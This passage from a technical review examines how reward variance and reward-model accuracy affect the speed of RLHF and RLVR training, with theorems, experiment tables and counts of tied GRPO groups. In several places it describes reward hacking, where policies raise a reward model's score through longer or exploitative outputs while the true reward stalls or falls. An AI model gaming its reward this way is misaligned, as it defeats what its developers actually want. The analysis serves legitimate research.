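| 65–128 | 0.19–0.25 | 36.6 | 1–10% |

The models trained on these same questions, so poor generalisation doesn't explain the small gains in the low-variance groups. But unlike the classifier experiments, these runs estimated the gradient from samples, so the small expected gradient and the lack of correct samples both limited improvement on the hard questions.

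The hard questions may also have required knowledge that the models lacked. Kim and colleagues examined a model of the same size trained by SFT on 800,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It improved on test questions in every group, including those the base model had never solved. They also ran SFT on a stronger model's answers to only those training questions that the base model had solved at least once, and accuracy on the hardest test questions barely rose. SFT doesn't depend on reward variance, so low variance can't be the only reason models improve slowly on hard questions.

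Kim and colleagues also argue that RL made some hard questions harder. Of the 18 test questions that the model answered correctly one to four times in 256 attempts before training, three had no correct answers after training. This is weak evidence, because we would expect two or three of the 18 to drop to zero by chance even if the model hadn't changed. A question with a true success rate of 2 in 256 has a 13% chance of getting no correct answers in another 256 attempts, and the average chance over rates from 1 to 4 in 256 is about 14%.

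*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared checkpoints of a model rather than individual prompts. Checkpoints that were more likely to solve a problem at least once in k attempts before RL generally also did better on that measure afterward. Some of this relationship is expected because a checkpoint that starts ahead can finish ahead without learning any faster.

### Hard prompts that improve anyway

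A model can sometimes learn from prompts it rarely answers correctly. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) divided its training prompts into hard and easy pools. On the ICLR Review dataset, 54% of the hard prompts initially got eight wrong answers out of eight, but 44% got a mix of right and wrong answers. The hard pool's success rate rose from about 8% to 23%. In the easy pool, 81% of prompts got eight right answers, and the success rate stayed at about 93%.

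Training only on hard prompts can also produce better results than training on all prompts. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a model trained only on hard prompts in a late stage scored 2.6% higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition than one trained on the full set in that stage. However, a prompt counted as hard if a 7-billion-parameter model had solved it at most 6 times out of 16, and a success rate of 6 in 16 gives a reward variance of 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25. The filter mainly removed prompts that the model usually solved, many of which had low variance because there was little left to learn.

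Initial variance also predicts early progress better than later progress. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) sorted problems by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. Problems with low perplexity tended to have higher success rates. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they gave larger reward gains early on, but the model soon answered more of them correctly every time, and those problems then provided no training signal. The high-perplexity problems eventually led to better scores on AIME 2024.

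Performance on a prompt can also improve because of training on other prompts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) treats prompts of similar difficulty as one task, since a policy often solves them in similar ways, and reports that the policy learns easy prompts fastest. Reward variance alone wouldn't predict this, because success rates of 10% and 90% both give a variance of 0.09. Transfer between prompts can make the correlation between a prompt's reward variance and its improvement understate or overstate the effect of that prompt's own gradient.

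A model can appear to suddenly start solving prompts on which it had no observed successes. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on the same 1,024 mathematics problems, with no KL penalty. They then continued training twice from the same early checkpoint, changing only the random sampling, and drew 64 answers per problem. In one continuation, 120 problems went from no correct answers to at least one, while 116 went from at least one to none. In the other, the numbers were about 118 and 103.

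Many of these apparent jumps must be luck. A problem with a steady success rate of 1% has a 47% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, so it will often switch between solved and unsolved without any learning. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's token choices near the beginning of failed answers were more uncertain on problems that later switched to solved than on those that stayed unsolved. The measured reward variance was zero for both groups, so it could not have been used to distinguish them.

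Reward variance helps only when it comes from choices that training can change. *p1* (2026) studied how to improve system prompts automatically (the instructions a model receives before a question), and separated the reward variance between system prompts from the variance between answers to the same system prompt. Across ten AIME questions, the gain in reward rose roughly in line with the variance between system prompts. If every system prompt leads to a 50% success rate, the rewards vary as much as they can, but no system prompt is better than another.

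Comparing different prompts can't fully separate the effects of low variance from those of difficulty. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing two rewards on the same programming tasks, which the starting model almost never solved. Training with GRPO failed when a program earned a reward only for passing every test. When the reward was the fraction of tests passed, nearly correct programs scored higher than worse ones, and the model began to learn.

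## Experiments that change the reward model

Comparing reward models on the same prompts, with the same starting policy, keeps difficulty fixed. It is also relevant to how developers choose a reward model, which is often by accuracy, the share of output pairs that the model ranks in the right order. Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are, but accuracy does not, so a reward model can have high accuracy and low reward variance, or the reverse.

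In 2025, Razin and colleagues proved two consequences of this for tabular policies and then ran experiments on language models. They distinguish the reward model's scores, which training tries to raise, from a true reward, which represents what people want. A reward model's accuracy is how well it agrees with the true reward.

### A perfect ranking with slow training

For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it rise fast.

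Razin and colleagues build the reward model that makes training slow by squeezing all the scores into an interval of width 1/T while keeping them in the right order. The standard deviation of the reward is then at most 1/T, so the lower bound on training time for tabular policies grows in proportion to T, which can be as large as we like.

The fast reward model gives a score of 1 to one good output, y⁺, whose true reward exceeds the initial average by more than γ. Every other output gets a score between 0 and y⁺'s initial probability, π(y⁺|x), with better outputs scoring lower. This reward model ranks a pair correctly only if the pair includes y⁺, so with 1,000 possible outputs its accuracy is at most 0.2%. But y⁺ is the only output with an above-average score, so training pushes towards it alone. If λ is small enough, the time needed to raise the average true reward by γ is at most of order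 1/π(y⁺|x).

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a tabular policy has four equally likely outputs.

| Output | True reward | Accurate model's score | Inaccurate model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.004 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| D | −0.9 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

The inaccurate model gets only three of the six pairs right. At the start of training, the true reward rises at a rate of

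Σ π(y|x)² · (true reward − its mean) · (score − its mean).

The rate is 0.00019 with the accurate reward model and 0.044 with the inaccurate one, about 235 times as fast. The formula multiplies the spread of the reward model's scores by their agreement with the true reward, so a reward model needs some of both.

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the candidates, so dividing all the scores by 1,000 would not change its results. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the candidate with the highest true reward, and Razin and colleagues prove that no other reward model can do better. With N = 2 in the example, the accurate model gives an average true reward of 0.375 and the inaccurate one gives 0.075.

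The slow case is less clear-cut when λ is above zero, because squeezing the scores also moves the best policy under the penalty towards the reference. For large T, the true reward may therefore never rise by γ. The wait defined in the theorem is then infinite, even though training hasn't stalled. With λ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, for example, the best policy changes the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities by at most 2%.

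### A reward model that suits one policy and not another

The second theorem doesn't have this problem, because its reward models use the full range of scores. It involves two good outputs, y₁ and y₂. One reward model gives y₁ a score of 1 and every other output −1, and the other does the same for y₂. There are also two starting policies with the same average true reward. The first produces y₁ with probability at least c and y₂ with probability at most 1/T², and the second does the reverse.

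For the first policy, the reward model that favours y₁ produces rewards with high variance, and the time to gain γ has an upper limit that doesn't depend on T. The reward model that favours y₂ gives −1 to nearly everything the policy writes, so the variance is tiny and the time to gain γ is at least proportional to T. The actual time would be closer to T², since the time to find a rare good output is inversely proportional to its probability. For the second policy, the results for the two reward models are reversed.

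This is a genuine stall at ordinary values of λ. With T = 1,000, the rare output starts with a probability of at most one in a million. If it starts at exactly one in a million and λ = 0.05, the best policy under the penalty produces it almost every time. The score gap of 2 divided by λ is 40, far more than the 13.8 needed to make up for the low starting probability. A ranking of reward models that ignores the starting policy therefore can't always identify the best one for RLHF.

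### Six reward models for one starting policy

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 good answers. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, provided the true reward in place of human judges. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that pairs each prompt with answers of differing quality. They used about 33,000 of its examples to train reward models and 8,284 for reinforcement learning.

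The experiments used five reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences. These models differ in how many of their training prompts came with on-policy pairs, which are pairs of answers sampled from the starting policy. The remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback answers, which other models wrote. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the reinforcement learning prompts. The scaling preserves the ranking of answers within each prompt, so the model's accuracy is still perfect.

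| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained, 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Trained, 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained, 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Trained, 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
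| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Razin and colleagues put the reward functions on one scale by dividing each by its standard deviation over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts. The total variance is then 1, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the fraction of the total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, that fraction is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which provide no training signal for making one answer to a prompt more likely than another.

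They trained the policy with RLOO, using λ = 0.05 and two outputs per prompt, so each output's advantage was its reward minus the other's. Each run covered the prompts three times, which took six epochs because their software counts half a pass as an epoch.

After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.982 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.834 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs had correlations of −0.762 and −0.283 with the same two gains. These coefficients evidently exclude the ArmoRM run, because the experiment has seven reward functions including ArmoRM, but the published rank correlations are only possible with six data points.

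The 0.982 correlation is partly due to the units, because a reward model that spreads answers to the same prompt further apart will show a larger gain for the same change in the policy. The correlation with true reward avoids this problem because ArmoRM measures every gain on the same scale. The corresponding rank correlation is 0.714, and a random ordering of six items would give a value at least that high about 7% of the time.

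The negative correlation for accuracy comes from a single reward model, the shrunken version of ArmoRM. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by reward variance, by accuracy on the policy's outputs, and by gain in training reward, so among them accuracy predicts the order of the gains as well as variance does.

Razin and colleagues ran four variations with the smaller Pythia-1B. The paper doesn't list the order of the true-reward gains in each variation, but the published rank correlations are enough to work it out. The table's last column shows where the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model ranks in that order.

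| Version | Variance and training reward | Variance and true reward | On-policy accuracy and true reward | Accurate low-variance model, by true-reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 5th of 6 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 5th of 6 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of rewards | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 3rd of 6 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 3rd of 6 |
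| Pythia-1B, SFT on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 5th of 6 |

The link between reward variance and true reward was much weaker in all four variations. The reward model trained without on-policy pairs came last in every version. It had a higher variance than the shrunken ArmoRM but was the least accurate on the policy's own outputs. This fits the formula for the four-output example, where spread helps only to the extent that the scores agree with the true reward. A simple average of reward variance and accuracy correlated with true reward more strongly than variance alone in all five versions, with correlations from 0.286 to 0.940.

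The theory doesn't fully explain the results with rescaled rewards. Razin and colleagues divided each reward function by the square root of its average reward variance, so that all of them started with the same average variance. The lower bound on training time depends on that average, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Yet the variances measured before rescaling still predicted the gain in training reward, at 0.936. Something other than the average must account for this, perhaps how evenly the variance is spread over the prompts.

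### Slow training or a nearby optimum?

The version of ArmoRM with shrunken scores was meant to show that low reward variance slows training. But shrinking the scores also changes which policy is best under the KL penalty, and the following calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that this change was drastic.

The average variance of 0.111 comes almost entirely from the prompts with unshrunken scores, where the variance must be about 0.22. On the other half, it is about a million times smaller, so the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.0005, a hundredth of λ (0.05). The best policy on those prompts gains only about 0.000004 in average reward, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.00004, using the approximations for small reward differences. Even rare, excellent outputs would gain little probability. An answer that ArmoRM rates five standard deviations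 above another would score only 0.005 higher after shrinking, and the best policy would raise its probability relative to the other answer by about 11%.

So on half of the prompts, the starting policy was already almost optimal for the objective. We would expect a flat reward on those prompts whether training stalled or worked perfectly, so we can't tell from this experiment which happened.

The practical lesson still holds, because the true reward rose slowly either way. The gradient was also tiny from the first step, before the penalty had any effect, so removing the penalty would probably not have helped within six epochs. However, the run can't show that the policy fell far short of the best policy under the penalty on those prompts.

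Razin and colleagues report that changing the shrinkage factor or the share of shrunken prompts made no significant difference to the trends. Changing λ didn't either, except that a very high value made progress extremely slow. They don't list the values they tried. Distinguishing the two explanations at a thousandfold shrinkage would require a λ below roughly 0.0005. A tenfold shrinkage at λ = 0.05 would also distinguish them, since the best policy would then diverge from the initial policy by about 0.4.

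Unmodified ArmoRM provides a cleaner comparison. Its reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5 within a prompt, ten times λ, so the best policy is far from the initial one. It is also perfectly accurate, because it defines the true reward. Yet in the first couple of epochs, the true reward rose faster with one of the trained reward models than with ArmoRM, and the gap was larger when SFT used UltraFeedback. This result is consistent with ArmoRM's lower variance and hard to explain by accuracy or a nearby optimum.

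Reward variance can predict gain even for a method that easily reaches its optimum, because the best policy itself gains more when variance is high. For small reward differences, its gain is the variance divided by a coefficient λ. *Learning from Failures* (2026) found a relationship of this form in controlled experiments with simple policies, where the improvement over supervised fine-tuning from reweighting the training examples tracked the reward variance divided by λ. A correlation between variance and gain is therefore not by itself evidence of slow optimisation.

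### Public reward models with several starting policies

Razin and colleagues also used each of four public reward models to train six starting policies for two epochs. On RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, the reward models scored 90.9 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B), 88.4 (GRM-Gemma-2-2B), 74.5 (RM-Tulu-V2-8B) and 65.4 (RM-Gemma-2B). The table gives the gain in true reward, averaged over three runs.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
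|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the starting policy, as the second theorem allows. Some of the differences are within the noise, including all those in the bottom row and the one between the top two results for Pythia-1B. But RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for the 1-billion-parameter Llama after SFT and clearly worse than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for Pythia-2.8B.

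It is less clear that reward variance explains the changes. In the theorem, the ranking of the two reward models reverses because the order of their variances reverses, but in these experiments that order hardly changes. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies and GRM-Gemma-2-2B the lowest, yet GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave the best result, narrowly, for Pythia-1B. The only two models whose variances change order are RM-Tulu-V2-8B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which have similar accuracies. Of these two, the one with the higher variance gave the better result for four of the six policies, which is little better than chance, and accuracy on the policy's own outputs predicts the better model about as well.

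RM-Gemma-2B, which had high reward variance but low accuracy, produced the largest gain in training reward for every policy but never the largest gain in true reward. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT, for example, it raised training reward by 0.870 and true reward by 0.243, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised training reward by only 0.418 but true reward by 0.272. Both results held when the experiment was repeated with GRPO on three of the policies.

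The two Instruct policies had lower reward variance than the matching SFT versions and improved less under every reward model. Low variance may have slowed their improvement, but Meta had already tuned these models to follow instructions, so they probably had less room to improve.

### Fast at first, then worse

A reward model with high variance and mediocre accuracy can produce better results than another reward model in a short run but worse results in a long one. In the main experiment, the true reward levelled off sooner with the trained reward models than with ArmoRM, and in some cases it began to fall while the training reward kept rising. This divergence is reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well for reasons people don't care about. The theorem on accurate and inaccurate reward models covers only the time to a first gain of γ, not what happens afterwards.

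Razin and colleagues also found that, at the same true reward, policies trained with perfectly accurate reward models had a much lower KL divergence from the starting policy than policies trained with less accurate ones. A less accurate model rewards some changes that don't improve the answers, and those changes still add to the divergence. Reward variance therefore matters more in choosing a reward model when the run has few training steps, and accuracy matters more when it has many steps or a tight limit on divergence.

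High accuracy on outputs that don't come from the policy being trained does little to prevent reward hacking. The reward model trained without on-policy pairs ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs from the policy it was used to train. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this gap in accuracy tended to cause reward hacking.

Other groups have seen reward models with similar test results behave very differently in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several ways of training a reward model, using a separate, stronger one as the judge. Three of them did about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but under PPO two of the three soon made the policy worse through reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scores rose mainly because answers got longer, while answer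 lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. It concludes that such weaknesses mattered more to the result than the RewardBench score. The policies in these runs moved too far in a bad direction rather than stalling, so a weak link between reward model accuracy and RLHF results isn't necessarily evidence that variance matters.

### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

Several earlier studies found that better reward models don't reliably produce better policies. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with four reward models of different sizes and training data. In best-of-16 sampling, the reward models improved the average result by 5.8 to 10.3 points. After PPO, the four policies averaged between 61.6 and 62.8 across the full set of tests, up from 56.8 before training. The reward model with the best RewardBench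 score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average. The largest effect was on school mathematics, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy to 58%, compared with 53% for a 13-billion-parameter one trained on the same data.

All four policies improved by about five points or more, so none of these runs stalled. Their similar results suggest that something other than the reward model limited their improvement.

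Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, created ten reward models by flipping different fractions of the preference labels. They treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so an optimum held close to the starting model by the penalty can't be the reason. Wen and colleagues point to over-optimisation against flawed rewards, which fits their setup because flipping labels directly adds errors.

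In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared reward models saved at different stages of training, using T5 models of three sizes as the policies. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies on all three criteria: relevance, factuality and completeness. For the smallest T5, the reward models that produced the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate reward models on relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards on factuality.

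This result only weakly supports the reward-variance explanation. Chen and colleagues tracked how rewards varied over the course of training, not how they varied across outputs for one prompt at the start. The reward models that judged the final policies were right only 70% to 78% of the time, about as often as the most accurate reward models in the comparison, so judging errors may explain part of the paradox.

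The largest comparison, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), covers 113 reward models. They built *RewardBench 2*, a harder accuracy test in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. Scores on the test correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. For PPO, with 17 reward models and λ = 0.05, the scores could be used to rule out bad reward models but not to pick the best one, because models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

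In one large exception, PPO results dropped sharply, even for some of the top scorers, when the reward model started from a different line of models than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Lowering λ to 0.0325 didn't close the gap. The same reward models did well in best-of-N sampling, which also used the policy's own outputs, so bad rankings probably don't explain the whole drop. Low reward variance for the mismatched policy could contribute, as in the second theorem. Reward hacking could also contribute, since PPO moves the policy towards outputs that best-of-N sampling would rarely produce.

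The data used to measure a reward model's accuracy also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with the gain in true reward, and that using it to choose a reward model led to poor results. Accuracy on the prompts used for reinforcement learning was a substantially better guide. Wen and colleagues likewise found that the link between accuracy and PPO results weakened as they rewrote more of the test prompts. However, sampling the test answers from the policy did not consistently help, so the advantage of on-policy accuracy in the Pythia experiments may not be general.

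### Later tests of reward variance

Few studies directly test whether reward variance predicts learning. *p1*, a study of automatic system prompt improvement, does so in a related setting. It found no gain from optimising a system prompt on the full set of AIME 2024 questions, but did find one from optimising on a single question with enough variance between system prompts. Using more questions made learning harder, probably because a system prompt that helps with one question can hurt on another, so average rewards differ less between prompts.

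Two studies looked at rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model uses to score an answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt and compared the variance of the overall score with that of its components. The average of all the criteria had a variance of 0.10, lower than any single category's; accuracy, for example, had 0.17. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since averaging five equally weighted, unrelated criteria with the same variance would cut the variance to a fifth. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a uniformly smaller spread does little harm by itself. Averaging does harm when an answer's strength on one criterion cancels its weakness on another and leaves the totals tied.

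Multiplying every score by the same constant does not fix the problem either. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs, and the trends did not change. Methods such as the one in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjust the rewards in other ways.

The other rubric study comes closest to the situation in the first theorem. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against judges of different sizes and types. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored a fixed set of answers accurately, but after 800 training steps it gave nearly the same score to all four answers in each group. The scores from a 1.7-billion-parameter judge of the same type varied more, and an outside evaluator rated the policy trained against that judge the best.

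The evidence is thin because it comes from eight groups per judge. A second 8-billion-parameter judge, which writes out its verdicts, also kept more variation but did not produce the best policy. Many of the constant scores at step 800 were close to the maximum, so the policy may have learned by then to satisfy the accurate judge almost every time. The low variance would then be a result of successful training against that judge, and only a measurement at the start of training could show whether it had been an obstacle.

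## Plateaus observed in training runs

Reward curves flatten in many published training runs, and low reward variance is only one possible cause. The model may have solved most of its prompts, the KL penalty may be offsetting further gains in reward, or the learning rate may be too low. To tell these causes apart, we need to know the reward variance within each prompt and how the KL divergence from π_ref and the policy's entropy change during the run. Studies of training on human preferences usually report reward and KL divergence. Studies of training on checkable answers have begun to count zero-variance groups, in which all sampled outputs for a prompt receive the same reward.

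### Training on human preferences

For *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. In one experiment they collected over 200,000 prompts to see whether a long PPO run would keep improving a policy. The training reward rose steadily, but scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The policy kept producing outputs that the reward model scored higher, so it had not stalled.

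Hou and colleagues reported reward, KL divergence and output length over time, but not the reward variance for each prompt. Low variance is also less of an obstacle with their method, because they divided each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does.

They suspect that an inaccurate reward model limits RLHF. But in their own experiments, best-of-N sampling with the same reward models improved the scores far more than PPO did, so the policy could already generate better answers and the reward models could identify them. Either the reward models made more mistakes on the outputs that PPO moved the policy towards, or PPO failed to learn from the reward models' accurate scores.

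Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. A stronger policy has less room to improve, and its answers to a prompt are more often all correct. It may also need a better reward model. The published measurements aren't enough to separate these causes.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with an algorithm that learns the value of each next token, on summarisation and on dialogue with an assistant. The two algorithms ended with similar rewards. Both may have reached the optimum that λ sets, or the same low-variance prompts may have held both back, since they shared a reward model and a starting policy. Varying λ better distinguishes these explanations, because it moves the optimum without changing the first gradient. The study varied λ, but the final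 rewards did not change smoothly with the KL divergence, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

Noise in the KL estimate can keep rewards low by itself. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) trained a model to write positive text and changed only the estimator for the KL penalty. The usual estimator uses the log-ratio of the sampled tokens. The alternative averages over every possible next token at each position, which gives the same result on average but varies less. The alternative led to higher rewards at a low KL divergence. Initial reward variance can't explain this difference, because it was the same with both estimators.

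Adding more prompts doesn't always help either. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and concludes that good prompts are scarce. New prompts with little reward variance could have caused the drop, because they take up space in each batch, but so could new prompts on which the policy can easily exploit the reward model.

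### How many groups are tied?

When rewards are either 1 or 0, the training software can count zero-variance groups from rewards it already has. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, counted them for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics without a KL penalty. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, examined the logs of a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 901 prompts through five runs, and *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) reports how many outputs remained in two runs after tied groups were filtered out. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* counted ties at the start of training on contracts, reviews of research papers and hospital records.

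| Source | Outputs per prompt | When | Share of tied groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Several sizes | During training | 28–45% |
| Yu and colleagues | 8 | Early, middle, late | 53.6%, 61.0%, 61.8% |
| *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* | 8 | Average over 120 steps | About 35% |
| *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* | 4 | Last logged step, two runs | 62.5%, 79.2% |
| *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* | 8 | Start, three datasets | 81%, 78%, 72% |

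The shares of tied groups are not directly comparable, because smaller groups tie more often. If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, a group of four outputs will tie 66% of the time, a group of eight 43% and a group of sixteen 19%.

The total share of tied groups also combines groups whose answers are all correct with groups whose answers are all wrong. If every prompt had the same success rate, the 58.8% average that Yu and colleagues found over the whole run would fit a success rate of about 6%, with nearly everything left to learn, or about 94%, with little left. For the three text datasets, which have separate figures, 57% to 76% of groups were all correct and only 5% to 15% were all wrong, so most of those ties came from prompts that the model could already answer.

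He and colleagues found that the share of tied groups early in training predicts final accuracy, explaining 62% of the variation across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size. They also note that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while the updates lose their effect. The share is clearly useful as a warning sign, but the correlation is weaker evidence that tied groups lower accuracy, because a smaller model or a harder problem set leads to both more all-wrong groups and lower accuracy, regardless of the gradient.

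### How the share changes during a run

Ties tend to become more common during training. Yu and colleagues measured such a rise, and *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) also found a persistent and generally growing share of tied groups in models trained to operate phone apps. It attributes this to coarse rewards and an increasingly predictable policy. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that, with a stronger base model or a longer run, the model gradually gets every sampled answer right on more prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on AllenAI's open models, calls shrinking batches a common problem with plain GRPO when the software removes tied groups.

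The mix of ties can change even when the total doesn't. He and colleagues note that all-wrong groups dominate early training when successes are rare. As the model learns, all-right groups take their place. The total could therefore stay at 60% while the model improves a great deal.

Individual prompts also move in and out of ties. Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web. About 20% of the 10,000 questions gave a tied group at one step and a mixed group later. Some had been too hard until the policy improved, and others too easy until the policy drifted and began to get them wrong. Part of the 20% must be due to chance, because each group had only four outputs. Even if the success rate on a question stays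 at 20%, a group of four will be tied 41% of the time.

Training before the reinforcement learning step can also cause ties. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that, in models that had gone through too much SFT, the share of groups with no gradient peaked at 85%. With groups of eight, more than half of the groups are tied once the success rate falls below about 8%. *RC-GRPO* (2026) offers a similar explanation for agents that call software tools: after strong SFT, the policy writes nearly the same thing each time, so the rewards match and learning stalls.

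Tied prompts still affect the policy if the run has a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 MATH problems on which a model's 512 answers were all correct or all incorrect. On these problems the KL term dominated the update, as expected from the gradient formula. In a batch where 60% of the groups are tied, only 40% supply a reward gradient, but all of them supply a penalty. This is roughly equivalent to multiplying the penalty coefficient λ by 2.5.

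### Learning despite many ties

A high share of ties at the start doesn't mean the run will stall. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a GRPO run on mathematics began with a training accuracy of 7.1%. The expected share of ties is lowest when all prompts have the same success rate, so with groups of eight, at least about 55% of the groups should have been tied at the first step. Yet accuracy reached 41.3% by step 50. The model evidently learned something from the prompts with mixed groups that carried over to the others, perhaps including the right answer format. Accuracy levelled off between 50% and 54% after about 150 steps.

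*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* tracked 156 prompts labeled "unlearnable", which received gradients but still didn't improve much. These prompts produced groups with mixed rewards in 32% of their appearances, compared with 47% for "learnable" prompts and 79% for easy ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also made their updates about 17% larger than those from easy prompts. Tied rewards reduced the training signal on these prompts but did not remove it, so something else must also have kept them from improving, such as updates that pointed in inconsistent directions.

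In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. With eight prompts per step for 300 steps, each of the 30 prompts came up about 80 times. The likely reason is that the model soon earned the full reward on most of them, for example by correctly refusing a harmful request in all eight outputs. The paper presents this only as a possible explanation, because it did not report the share of tied groups (those whose outputs all earned the same reward), which could have been counted from the existing logs.

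### NVIDIA's ProRL runs

The most detailed account of a plateau with a KL penalty is *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA's work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used GRPO with 16 outputs per prompt, removed groups whose outputs all received the same reward, and set the KL coefficient to 0.0001. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight runs.

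| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First four kinds of problem | Validation scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Reset, otherwise the same set-up | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Outputs suddenly became longer as the model repeated its answers |
| 4–5 | Penalised outputs that failed to end | Outputs became somewhat shorter, and gains later levelled off |
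| 6–7 | 32 outputs per prompt, two resets | Scores rose again |
| 8 | Longer outputs allowed, back to 16 per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

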